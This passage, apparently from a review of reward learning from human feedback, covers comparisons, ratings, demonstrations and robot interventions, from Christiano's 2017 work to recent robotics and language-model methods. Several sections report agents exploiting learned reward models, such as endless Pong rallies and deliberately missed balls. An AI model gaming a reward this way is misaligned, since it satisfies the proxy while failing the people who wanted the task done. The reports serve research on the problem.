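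The person judges a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward for each step. Suppose one clip shows the robot in the corridor moving right twice, and another shows it moving right and then left. The person prefers the first clip. One move right appears in both clips and cancels out, so the difference between their total predicted rewards is $\hat r(\text{right}) - \hat r(\text{left})$. To fit this preference, the model must assign a higher reward to moving right than to moving left. With many overlapping clips, training can identify which moments people like.

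Christiano and colleagues add to this basic method by assuming that one answer in ten is random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. This lowers the 73 per cent to about 71. They also average three reward models and show people the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. On some tasks, choosing pairs this way worked less well than choosing them at random.

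The timing of the comparisons mattered more. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal, and the agent exploited the gaps. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the same rally going endlessly. The person therefore has to keep making comparisons as the agent's behaviour changes, though less often as training goes on.

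### What people taught in 2017

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its progress. Contractors read a short description of each task and answered most questions in 3 to 5 seconds. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also trained agents with answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On most tasks, human answers were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as the program's. With 1,400 of the program's answers, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it also rewarded behaviour that usually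 comes before success. A well-chosen potential provides the same benefit.

The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents learned a good deal on most of them, but often less than agents trained on the game's score. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, agents trained on human comparisons did better than agents trained on the score with the same learning algorithm. An agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car and so rarely earns a reward from the score, but people gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking.

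These benchmarks are a weaker test of human judgment than they may seem. The contractors received written criteria, such as preferring the robot whose centre moved further right, and they played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. Each result based on human answers came from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the robotics tasks.

The new behaviours fit the original argument better, though the researchers again acted as the judges. They taught the one-legged robot to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons and a two-legged robot to run on one leg with 800, each in under an hour. They also used about 1,300 comparisons to teach an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars, which the game's score doesn't reward.

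### Fewer human hours, many more steps

People compared 5,500 pairs of Atari clips, each 25 steps long. The clips covered at most 275,000 steps, or about half of 1 per cent of the 50 million steps for which the agents trained. Judging them took roughly five hours, whereas watching all 50 million steps at the game's normal speed would take about 926 hours.

The method therefore saved human time but not environment steps. It took 50 million steps on Atari, five times the figure of about 10 million that Warnell and colleagues gave for it. Live scoring saves steps instead. Deep TAMER's agents took only about 18,000 steps in Bowling. The experiments used different games, so they don't show which method is better.

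Using many training steps is reasonable in a simulator. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so using fewer steps would have saved little money. On a physical robot, 50 million steps at 10 per second would take nearly two months of continuous operation.

### Fewer comparisons and less practice

PEBBLE reduced the amount of both human feedback and agent experience needed for training. Christiano and colleagues had used learning algorithms that discard old experience, because its rewards soon become outdated as the reward model changes. PEBBLE keeps old experience in a replay buffer and recalculates every stored reward whenever the reward model changes, so the experience stays useful.

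PEBBLE also has the agent explore before people judge it, so that its first clips are varied enough to compare. An untrained agent twitches at random, and it is hard to say which of two twitches is better. For its first 10,000 steps, the agent therefore learns only from a curiosity bonus, which grows with the distance between its current state and similar states it has already visited.

On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched agents trained on the true reward after 1,400 answers from a program. The older method did not match its own version trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. Lee and colleagues also judged clips themselves and taught the one-legged robot a backflip with 50 comparisons, down from 900 in 2017. At the contractors' speed, 50 comparisons would take about four minutes. However, the researchers knew the system well, and nobody measured whether the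 two backflips were equally good.

Later researchers have looked for ways to get more from each answer. *SENIOR* (2025) selects clips with clearly different movements, which are easier to compare, and encourages the agent to explore the kinds of states that people prefer. It worked on six simulated and four real robot tasks. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses comparisons to improve a rough reward that someone has already written. Five volunteers made 400 comparisons during the first 200,000 steps of a simulated window-opening task, and the agent learned faster than with PEBBLE. But the volunteers could see a reward total above each clip, so they were not judging only by what the robot did.

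AI models can also do part of the judging. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) use a small model to label most pairs by matching images to a written task description. Only uncertain pairs go to a more reliable judge, which may be a person or a larger AI model. On simulated robot tasks, this reduced the number of answers needed from the reliable judge by 50 to 80 per cent. Reusing the small model on related tasks increased the total reduction to between 75 and 90 per cent.

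An AI judge can also rank more than two clips at a time. A ranking of four clips has 24 possible orders and can provide up to 4.6 bits of information, while a choice between two provides at most one bit. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) therefore uses a vision-language model to rank several clips and trains the reward model on the whole ranking.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the fewest human comparisons, training a real robot arm with 5 for lifting a banana and 10 for opening a drawer. The method labelled another 2,000 to 3,000 pairs itself, and did better than plain copying or learning from the human comparisons alone. Training used only recorded behaviour, so the robot needed no further practice. However, a person had first recorded 50 attempts at each task by steering the arm with a keyboard, and only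 half of them succeeded. Those recordings presumably took far longer than the comparisons.

Most of the reported savings come from experiments in which a program, rather than a person, compares the clips using the true reward. Such a program gives consistent answers without tiring, and it can distinguish clips that look identical to a person. According to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, fewer than half of the comparison-based algorithms published between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on people other than their own developers. The progress since 2017 is real, but how many labels an ordinary user would need is much less certain.

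### What a comparison leaves open

A comparison shows which of two clips was better but, unlike a live score, not whether either was good. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the clips' total rewards, so totals of 102 and 101 give the same 73 per cent probability that the higher-scoring clip is preferred as totals of 2 and 1. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine the reward's zero point.

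Adding a constant to every reward can change what the agent learns. Suppose a reward model for the corridor gives 0 for each move right and −1 for each move left. The model would fit every comparison equally well if both rewards were 1 higher. With the original rewards and $\gamma = 0.9$, walking straight to the charger returns 0, and going back and forth forever returns about −4.7. With the higher rewards, walking straight to the charger returns about 3.4 and going back and forth forever returns about 5.3, so the robot gets a higher return by never reaching the charger.

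The problem arises because reaching the charger ends the attempt. If every attempt lasts equally long, the added constant changes all returns by the same amount, so the missing zero point does no harm. Christiano and colleagues met this condition by removing early endings from their tasks, though they did so because an ending can reveal information about the goal.

Comparisons don't firmly fix the scale of the predicted rewards. A gap of 1 between two clips' totals means that people prefer the better clip 73 per cent of the time, so the size of the gap reflects how consistently they choose, not necessarily how much better the clip is. If everyone prefers clip 1, the formula's fit keeps improving however large the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the rewards to a fixed spread.

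### When comparing beats scoring

Two scores also show which item is higher, which could make scores more useful than direct comparisons. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks, none of which involved watching an agent. For each task, they recruited 100 people online and randomly assigned them either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and checked both sets of answers.

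| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
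| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their errors are disagreements between people. Comparing was faster and more accurate on every task. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first giving each a number in their heads. Part of the time saved may come from making one choice instead of entering two numbers.

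A more accurate answer can still carry less information. If people give $n$ scores for $d$ items, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of $\sigma_c$, the best guaranteed average squared error per item is

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

The error from comparisons also grows with $d/n$, but it depends on the noise in people's comparisons and on how widely the items differ in quality. When one item is far better than another, nearly everyone picks it, so the answers give little information about the size of the gap. Collecting more answers improves both methods at the same rate. According to *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), the better choice depends on the two noise levels and the range of quality, not on the number of answers or items. The bounds are too loose to give an exact threshold, so Shah and colleagues recommend a small trial on items with known answers.

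Comparisons can have an advantage over scores even without human error. Christiano and colleagues trained some reward models on the true total reward for each clip and others on comparisons derived from the same totals. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely that the network had trouble predicting them. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

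### Rating one clip at a time

A person can also rate recorded clips one at a time, for example as bad, fair or good. Like a live score, the rating gives some idea of a clip's absolute quality. White, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that ratings also carry more information than comparisons, since a choice among five grades provides up to 2.3 bits.

In one test, 20 people with no experience of the tasks each spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. The agents then continued training alone until they had taken 4 million steps. People gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. They also found comparing more demanding and more discouraging, though they liked the two methods equally.

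For the same amount of human time, agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons in one running task, and as well or better in a swimming task. In the running task, one person's ratings produced an agent that did very badly. The differences are modest given groups of seven people per task.

The participants in this study could only choose between good and bad, so each rating carried at most one bit, the same as a comparison. Ratings probably had the advantage because they were faster, not richer, since participants watched one clip instead of two. The result doesn't contradict the findings of Shah and colleagues, because their participants mostly had to give exact numbers. Comparing clips seems easier than scoring them precisely, but not easier than sorting them into a few broad grades.

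More grades help only up to a point. When one of the researchers rated clips of the running robot, agents did better with three to seven grades than with two or eight. White and colleagues also note that people's standards may drift, and that the reward model does not learn to distinguish between clips with the same grade. They suggest starting with ratings to find good behaviour quickly, then using comparisons to refine it.

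Their way of training the reward model causes a further problem. It pulls the predicted totals of all clips with the same grade towards a single value, although some "good" clips are better than others. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* uses only the order of the grades. The method takes one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by their predicted totals, and measures how far these ranks are from the grades:

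$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\text{rank}_i - \text{grade}_i\right)^2$$

If three clips have grades 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3$, or about 0.67. It falls to zero when the order is right. In training, a smooth approximation of the ranks lets the network learn from small changes. If people grade without error, the reward they have in mind always minimizes this loss, but it doesn't always minimize the one that White and colleagues used.

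With simulated answers on six walking, running and standing tasks, the ranking method matched or beat PEBBLE and two newer comparison methods. It learned faster than all of them on three tasks and reached a higher final level on four. Each method received the same number of answers, but a comparison involves two clips, so a person making comparisons would have watched twice as many. The study with real people compared only two ways of learning from ratings, and the new one did better, even though participants used from 4 to 12 grades and sometimes gave a grade to just one clip.

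*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) also used simulated answers to test six kinds of input on ten tasks. Ratings and comparisons were both competitive, and no kind of input was best on every task. Descriptions, which assign a value to a whole group of similar situations, often did best. However, each reward model learned from 10,000 labels, far more than most people would be willing to give.

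### One hidden reward behind every answer

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe all these kinds of input with a single formula. They assume that the person has a reward $r$ in mind and chooses from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. Each option $c$ stands for some behaviour $\psi(c)$, and options that stand for better behaviour are more likely:

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

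The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they become less likely to make mistakes. With two clips and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Human input | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Clip 1 or clip 2 | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have shown | The behaviour shown |
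| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person expected instead |
| Physical correction | Every way of pushing the robot | The robot's path, bent to follow the push |
| Off switch | Switch the robot off or leave it on | Stopping there, or carrying on |

In the formula, a demonstration is a choice from all possible sequences. The 10-step task has 1,048,576 of them, so one demonstration can provide 20 bits. But demonstrating requires a much more reliable person than comparing does. Suppose the right sequence has a reward of 1 and all others have 0. At $\beta = 1$, a person would choose the right sequence over another one 73 per cent of the time, but would demonstrate it less than three times in a million. To demonstrate it 90 per cent of the time, they would need a $\beta$ of about 16. Jeon and colleagues therefore allow a different $\beta$ for each kind of input.

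If separate answers depend only on the hidden reward, an agent can multiply their probabilities and learn from any mixture of them. But this requires knowing which options the person was considering. A comparison shows both options on the screen, whereas the agent has to infer the options behind a demonstration and may get them wrong. For example, if someone takes a slow route because the controls make the fast one too difficult, the agent may infer that they prefer the slow route.

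Jeon and colleagues also had a simulated robot choose which kind of input to request next. Demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons became better later for fine-tuning. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in small simulated worlds. Demonstrations ruled out the most candidate rewards when there were five queries of each kind, but comparisons ruled out more when queries were unlimited. A perfect demonstration shows that one way of acting is at least as good as every alternative, but it doesn't show which of two flawed attempts is worse. Comparisons can eventually rank all the ways of acting.

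## The case for combining demonstrations with judgments

If demonstrations are most useful early in training and comparisons later, the two can be used in that order. A person can show the agent roughly how to do the task, let it practise, and then judge the results.

Demonstrations and comparisons also make up for each other's weaknesses. An agent that only copies demonstrations is limited to roughly its demonstrator's level, and an agent learns little from comparisons while it still acts at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, add that a person's comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information an hour. Demonstrations can take the agent to the parts of a game worth judging, and comparisons can then improve how it plays them.

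### Nine Atari games without a score

Ibarz and colleagues combined DQfD, which pre-trains an agent on recorded play, with the reward model of Christiano and colleagues. They hid the score, lost lives and the ends of games from the agent. Training went as follows:

1. The researchers took Hester and colleagues' recordings of the nine games, with 12 to 84 minutes of play each.
2. The agent learned to imitate the recordings and then played by itself, while the system cut its play into clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
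3. A judge compared 500 pairs of clips, and a reward model learned from the answers.
4. The agent trained on the recordings again, this time with a predicted reward for every step.
5. The agent played for 100,000 steps, the judge compared more clips, and the reward model trained on all the answers so far. This stage ran 500 times, for a total of 50 million steps.

The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of work at 750 an hour. Shorter schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. In most runs, a program judged the clips and preferred the one with the higher game score, but in some, contractors judged them. Some runs also included up to 1,000 comparisons that needed no judge, because the system paired the agent's early clips with clips from the recordings and marked the recordings as better.

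| Game | Demonstrator's average | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and the game's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Hero | 71,023 | not given | 35,000 | 106,000 |
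| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |

The agents in the two comparison columns learned from 6,800 simulated answers, and the combined agents also had the comparisons that needed no labeling. The combination beat pure imitation in at least seven of the nine games, and in six of them it did so even on the shortest schedule. Ibarz and colleagues count the results in Pong and Enduro as superhuman.

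Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations did better after 1,133 comparisons than an agent without them after 6,800. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single playthrough, improved the results considerably, and half of them worked about as well as the full set. Across the nine games, adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

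But in six games the combined agent scored well below the person it had copied. In Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 3,000 points against the demonstrator's 33,220. The same learning algorithm reached only 4,640 when trained on the game's real score, so most of that gap came from the algorithm rather than the comparisons. In Seaquest, the agent fell short partly because the comparisons did not convey how many more points the game awards for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies, and it never learned to resurface.

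The results also suggest that judgments can't always take over from demonstrations during training. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the pressure to imitate, the agent improved in Enduro, where the demonstrator had played poorly, but got worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Private Eye, comparisons seriously harmed the agent unless they included the automatic comparisons favouring the demonstrations. When rewards are very hard to find, the agent seems to need demonstrations throughout training.

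### Human judges and frozen reward models

Agents trained on contractors' judgments did about as well as those trained on the simulated judge's in most games and better in Beam Rider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors mislabelled between 5 and 10 per cent of the pairs, which did little harm except in Montezuma's Revenge.

The people judging clips were supposed to teach the agent to score, but they also applied their own ideas about good play, which may have been reasonable. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked clips down when the character died, although dying does not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes earn more predicted reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart.

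A reward model can also fail when the judge stops too early. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents with finished reward models from their most successful runs, with no further comparisons. This did not work significantly better in any game than training the agent and the reward model together, and it worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour to which the model gave too much reward.

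During ordinary training, such behaviour soon appears in the clips, and the judge can mark it down. Some temporary exploitation still occurred, especially when the judge made many mistakes, but it persisted only when the reward model was frozen. Demonstrations therefore reduce the number of judgments an agent needs, but the judging has to continue during training, as it did in 2017.

### An intervention shows and judges at once

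When a driving instructor grabs the wheel, the learner finds out that something was going wrong and sees how to correct it. When the instructor doesn't intervene, the learner can assume that the driving is good enough. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) built an algorithm called Expert Intervention Learning around these two signals.

The algorithm treats each signal as a constraint on the learner's Q-values. Let $B$ be the lowest Q-value that the person will tolerate. In terms of reward, the constraints are

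$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a) &\ge B && \text{while the person stays out} \\
Q(s,a) &< B && \text{just before the person takes over} \\
Q(s,a_E) &> Q(s,a) && \text{for every other action } a \text{, while the person is in control}
\end{aligned}
$$

where $a_E$ is the person's action. Suppose the robot in the corridor moves right from squares 1 and 2, then turns back from square 3. The person takes over on square 2 and steers it to the charger. HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger that copies what people do after taking control, would learn from the person's three moves. Expert Intervention Learning also learns that the robot's first two moves were acceptable and that turning back was not.

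In tests with a real and a simulated car, the algorithm learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute of driving. The expert also spent time watching. The algorithm aims only for "good enough" driving, so the expert has no reason to correct a car that is slow but safe. Spencer and colleagues accept this trade-off because learning the best action in every situation would require asking the expert what to do in each one.

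### HIL-SERL

A robot that also learns from a reward can keep improving after the person stops intervening. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines demonstrations, corrections and trial and error.

An operator first steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart and then provides the reward, which is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

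The robot then practises the task, learning from RLPD's equal mixture of human data and its own practice data. Whenever the robot gets stuck or is about to fail, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse. The system adds these corrections to both halves of the data, but the robot's own actions only to the practice half. The operator intervenes often at first and less as the robot improves. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over long enough to finish the task, because this makes the robot's value estimates too high.

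Robots trained with both demonstrations and judgments learned 12 tasks, including inserting a memory card, putting together parts of a shelf and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, and succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours per task, except for fitting a timing belt, which took 6. Robots that only copied people succeeded in 49.7 per cent of attempts on average, although for most tasks they received about the same number of demonstrations and corrections. They were also slower, taking 9.6 seconds per attempt compared with 5.4.

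Further tests on three tasks separated the effects of the different kinds of help:

| Training | Memory card insertion | Dashboard assembly | Object flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copying 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Trial and error with 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Demonstrations were enough for flipping an object in a pan, a quick movement that is hard to interrupt. Inserting the card and fitting the dashboard require continual small adjustments, and on these tasks ten times the usual number of demonstrations did not make up for the lack of corrections. This is strong evidence for combining demonstrations with corrections on precise tasks, although all three comparisons come from the laboratory that built the system.

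Other laboratories have had less success with HIL-SERL. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 81 per cent over five tasks, including 85 per cent on memory card insertion. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 58 per cent over five other tasks, and 10 per cent on the hardest. Both teams were comparing HIL-SERL with their own methods and may have tuned it less carefully, but the original perfect scores probably also depended on skilled operators and well-prepared equipment.

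### Practice for large robot models

HIL-SERL trains a small network for each task. Many newer robots start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), at the company Physical Intelligence, trained one called $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a successor to pi-0.5. It first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots, then from demonstrations of the particular task it would perform.

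Next, the robot practised while people labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes took over to correct it. Each step scored −1 point, failure added a large penalty and success added none, so a second network could learn to predict how many steps remained. Suppose it predicts six more steps before an action and four afterwards. The advantage of the action is $-1 - 4 + 6 = +1$. If it predicts seven afterwards, the advantage is −2.

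The robot's policy trains on both good and bad actions, each with a text label showing whether its advantage was above a chosen threshold. When the robot is in use, the policy always receives the "positive" label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training. This lets it learn from failed attempts without copying them. The system also labels every human correction as positive, whatever the second network predicts.

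Practice more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final model succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time on all tasks except varied laundry, and it made espresso for 13 hours without a break. Assembling boxes took more data. In each of two rounds, the robots made 600 attempts alone and 360 with an expert ready to intervene. Boxes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

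Outcome labels alone can remove a specific fault. The robot often folded one T-shirt with the collar facing down, so Amin and colleagues ran two rounds of 600 attempts and counted an attempt as a success only if the collar was correctly placed. The robot then succeeded 97 per cent of the time, without any corrections or new demonstrations.

They see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and reach parts of a task that the robot would not find alone. Taking over interrupts the robot, experts vary in how well they do it, and a correction can't easily teach a robot to work a little faster. They therefore put demonstrations first, for basic competence, followed by corrections for serious errors and then judged practice for speed and reliability. The robot also learns in batches. The review *Physical AI* (2026) notes that engineers can use the pauses between batches to check whether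 an improvement holds up on the physical robot.

### Bad corrections and undeserved credit

Labelling every correction as good works only if the operator is good at correcting. In *ROVE* (2026), researchers at XPENG Robotics and three universities tested a humanoid robot with flexible hands, which an operator controls with their own body through motion capture. Even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled a hand back while adjusting to the robot's position. When the researchers used HG-DAgger to train a robot to copy the takeovers directly, it was hesitant too, and did worse on both tasks than one trained on demonstrations alone.

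ROVE divides each takeover into an adjustment period and a recovery. It applies a penalty at the end of the adjustment, so the actions before that point look bad and the recovery does not. It also estimates values optimistically, by minimising

$$\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}[\,\hat V < V\,]\right|\,(\hat V - V)^2$$

where $V$ is the current estimate, $\hat V$ is the value that the data suggest, and the bracket equals 1 when that value is lower than the estimate. With $\tau = 0.5$, the result is the ordinary average. Suppose two recoveries from the same position have returns of −100 and −20. Their average is −60, but with $\tau = 0.9$ the estimate is −28, much closer to the better recovery. A clumsy takeover therefore does less to hide the fact that the position was recoverable.

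Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, the robot's success rate rose from 45.0 to 80.0 per cent at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent at putting bread in a toaster. The system also learned values from videos of people doing the tasks, so the improvement did not come only from how it treated takeovers.

A good correction can also mislead the robot. If the robot in the corridor turns back, and a person then steers it to the charger, the final reward spreads back over the whole attempt. Turning back now looks like part of a successful plan. Liu and colleagues designed their method, PACT, to remove this undeserved credit. A small network learns from demonstrations what steady progress looks like, then marks the stretch before a takeover where progress went backwards. At the moment of takeover, PACT compares the estimates for the robot's action $a^\pi$ and the person's action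 $a^H$:

$$A_{\text{cf}} = \max\left(Q(s,a^{\pi}) - Q(s,a^{H}),\,0\right)$$

If the estimates are 0.8 for the robot's action and 0.6 for the person's, PACT lowers the learning targets in the marked stretch by up to the difference, 0.2, with the largest reduction at the end. If the person's action already has the higher estimate, the targets don't change. PACT also pulls the policy directly towards the person's action and away from the robot's action it replaced.

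On five tasks, PACT averaged 82.5 per cent success, compared with 58.0 per cent for HIL-SERL, and cut average training time from 81 to 63 minutes. The person controlled the robot for 32.3 per cent of steps, down from 47.1 per cent. This implies that hands-on time fell from roughly 40 minutes per task to 24, though the person presumably still had to watch the rest of the training.

PACT assumes that the person's action is better than the robot's. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, give the robot's own experience more say. Their method also pushes the policy towards the person's action, but with a strength based on

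$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left[Q(s,a^{H}) - Q(s,a^{\pi})\right]}}$$

where $a^\pi$ is what the current policy would do. If the two actions have equal estimates, $\beta$ is 0.5, and it falls further if the robot's action looks better. A correction from the first ten minutes therefore loses influence once the robot has found something at least as good. On three tasks, the method needed substantially less human intervention than earlier ones and learned faster.

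When the person's action has a lower estimated value than the robot's, PACT favors the person's action and the other method favors the robot's. Early in training the estimates are poor, so favoring the person's action makes sense. Later, or with a clumsy operator, the estimates may be the better guide. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods directly.

### Reducing the human work

An operator who controls a robot for a third of its training can't supervise many robots at once. Deng and colleagues therefore trained a model called UniIntervene to do most of the intervening. It estimates the robot's progress at every step and takes over after a sustained stall, but not after a brief drop, which is normal when a robot regrasps an object or lines up a part. After taking over, it searches records of earlier interventions for a similar failure, finds a better position that the robot reached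 afterwards, and steers the robot towards it.

With this model, human control fell from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent of steps. Average success rose from 81 to 88 per cent, but this could be chance, because it is a difference of only seven successes in 100 test attempts, 20 on each of five tasks. The reduction in human work is much clearer, though it doesn't count the earlier interventions the model learned from. The overall reduction should therefore grow as robots reuse the records of those interventions.

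A system can also give each correction more weight. In *DexHiL*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm with a many-fingered hand to pull out tissues and pick up soft toys. Corrections made up a small part of the data, so the system weighted them to count for half of the training. If one sample in ten is a correction, each correction gets a weight of 5 and every other sample gets about 0.56. The system also discarded everything before the last human takeover in each attempt. After three rounds, success rates on the two tasks were 20 and 30 per cent higher than after training on the same amount of recorded data without live corrections.

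These systems still usually start with demonstrations. *ReF-HIL* (2026), another successor to HIL-SERL, begins each task with 20 successful demonstrations, and the robot then practises with human corrections.

### The same order in language models

Developers of language models adopted a similar order. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers. Contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. A reward model learned from the rankings, and reinforcement learning against this reward model improved the answers. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At each size, the fully trained model also did better than one trained only by imitation.

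The 2025 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same first two stages in current practice, supervised examples and then preferences. Developers now often add reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, which replaces much of the human judging.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested whether the supervised examples were necessary. In 2025 it reported that R1-Zero, a model trained with automatically checked answers and no supervised examples of reasoning, had learned to reason well. But its writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began training its main model, R1, on a few thousand worked examples. R1-Zero had also imitated human examples earlier, when it was trained to predict a vast amount of human writing. The experiment therefore suggests only that a capable model can do without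 a separate demonstration stage.

Ordinary use can also provide both kinds of signal at once. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a personal AI agent on what happens after each of its actions, including the user's next message. A separate judge model reads the message and rates the action as good, bad or neutral several times, and the majority vote becomes a score of +1, −1 or 0. The score is positive if the user says "that worked" and probably negative if they ask for the same thing again.

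Some replies also contain a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first". The judge model turns this into a short hint and adds it to the original request. The system then compares the agent's probability for each word with and without the hint. Suppose the agent gives a word that begins the file check a probability of 5 per cent without the hint and 60 per cent with it. The training signal for that word is $\log(0.60/0.05)$, or about 2.5, which pushes the agent to choose the word even without the hint. A limit on this signal prevents any single word from dominating the training.

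A score is available after almost every action but gives only one number for the whole response. A correction is rarer but shows which words should change, so the system adds the two training losses. A bad hint could destabilise training, so when several hints are possible, the system picks the one whose likeliest words overlap most with those the agent would already have chosen.

In simulations of users from different professions, the agent adapted to each user's preferences within about 10 sessions. It learned more efficiently than agents that adapted through a memory or a growing set of skills. The simulated users may have been easier to interpret than real ones. A real user who repeats a request may have changed their mind, and the judge model could then score a good answer badly.

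## Whether an hour of judging buys more than an hour of showing

Adding demonstrations to comparisons roughly halved the human time that Atari agents needed, but someone with only an hour may still have to choose between them. Supporters of comparisons argue that people can recognise good behaviour long before they can produce it. Others favour demonstrations because a minute of recorded play contains hundreds of actions, while a person can make a few dozen judgments at most in that time.

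Bıyık writes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that choosing between two robot movements is often easier than physically guiding the robot through the task. But each choice provides so little information that the robot may need many more rounds of interaction. Whether an hour is better spent judging or demonstrating therefore depends on how much easier judging is and how much less information each judgment provides.

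### Sixteen students and two small tasks

In 2011, Knox, Taylor and Stone directly compared judging with showing in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*. They had 16 students from an introductory computer science course teach the same two tasks both ways. One was Cart Pole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 300 steps. The other was Mountain Car, which Knox and Stone had already used to test TAMER.

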